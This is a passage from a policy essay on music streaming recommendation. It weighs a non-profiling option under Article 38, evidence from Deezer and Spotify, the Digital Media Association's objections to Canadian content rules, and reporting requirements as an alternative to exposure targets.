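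Turning off profiling in music streaming would probably help the most popular artists. Deezer's editors favoured more popular artists than its algorithms did. In Spotify's podcast experiment, popular suggestions led listeners to a wider range of categories than personalised ones did, but concentrated follows on fewer podcasts. Turning off profiling might therefore broaden an individual's listening somewhat while hurting the lesser-known artists whom the European Parliament wants to help.

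The podcast experiment isn't an exact test of Article 38, because its "popular" suggestions still depended on each user's age, gender and country, and predicting someone's interests from such details is arguably profiling too. A list that ignored these details would be the same for younger and older listeners. That may matter more to older listeners, since a study cited by Hesmondhalgh and colleagues found that recommending the most popular items satisfied younger people more easily, while middle-aged and older listeners did better with systems that drew on the tastes of similar users.

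Dropping the profile wouldn't necessarily end narrow recommendations either. A radio station built from one Évora song needs no information about Marta, only about which songs people group together, and it may well play morna all night. For the same reason, a sequence of videos could become more extreme without any profile, if each recommendation depended only on the video before it. (The unpersonalised YouTube recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected didn't do this.)

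The option still seems worth having, because people may want it for privacy and comparing the two versions would show them what personalisation does. But listeners have to find the setting and use it, and those who do are unlikely to be the ones who let an app choose all day.

### The services' objections

Music services say that people already find what they want. The Digital Media Association, which represents the leading streaming companies, told the Canadian regulator that 85% of users in a poll were satisfied and 80% found it easy to discover Canadian music (DIMA, 2025). The poll is good evidence that people who look for Canadian music can find it without much trouble. It is weaker evidence about what the services offer to people who aren't looking, and it can't show what listeners would have enjoyed had they heard it.

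DIMA also objects to judging success by the share of streams that go to Canadian music. It argues that streaming isn't zero-sum, because satisfied users listen to more music. If Canadian music went from 10 billion streams out of 100 billion to 12 billion out of 150 billion, its share would fall from 10% to 8% even though people played more of it.

The arithmetic is right, but musicians have reason to care about the share, because services usually divide most royalties according to each recording's share of streams. In this example, Canadian musicians would earn less unless the total paid out had grown by at least 25%. Places on a home page are also more zero-sum than streams. If Marta's screen shows ten albums, a new one can appear only if it replaces another.

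The broadest objection is that regulation would limit listeners' freedom. In DIMA's *Let Canadians Choose* (2026), the association's president said, "Canadians, not the CRTC, should decide what music they discover and enjoy." This is persuasive for chosen listening, and a rule that altered search results or people's own libraries would be hard to defend. It is less persuasive for programmed listening, where the company decides what to play. Spotify's Discovery Mode even lets a commercial arrangement affect that decision. For programmed listening, the question is whose aims, besides the listener's, should influence the ranking.

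DIMA replies that listeners do shape programmed music, because the service responds to their choices. That is true, but listeners can react only to the music the service plays them.

A badly designed rule could also harm the musicians it is meant to help. Suppose 1,000 fans hear a Québécois song and 60% of them finish it. To meet a target, the service then plays it to 9,000 people with no interest in that style, and 20% finish it. The overall rate drops to 24%, and a recommender that relied on that average would start recommending the song much less, even to fans. One that predicted each person's response separately would keep playing it to them. Regulators could lower the risk by asking services to try local songs first on listeners who might like them, as a sensible service would do anyway when exploring.

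Reporting rules may be more useful to listeners than exposure targets. Canadian regulators already want services to record how often they show Canadian work and how often people respond. Services could use the same logs to measure what share of each listener's recommendations is new to them, by song, artist and style, and how that share changes from year to year. No regulator seems to have asked for this, though it would test the claim that Spotify has become more cautious without requiring anyone to hear a song they didn't want.
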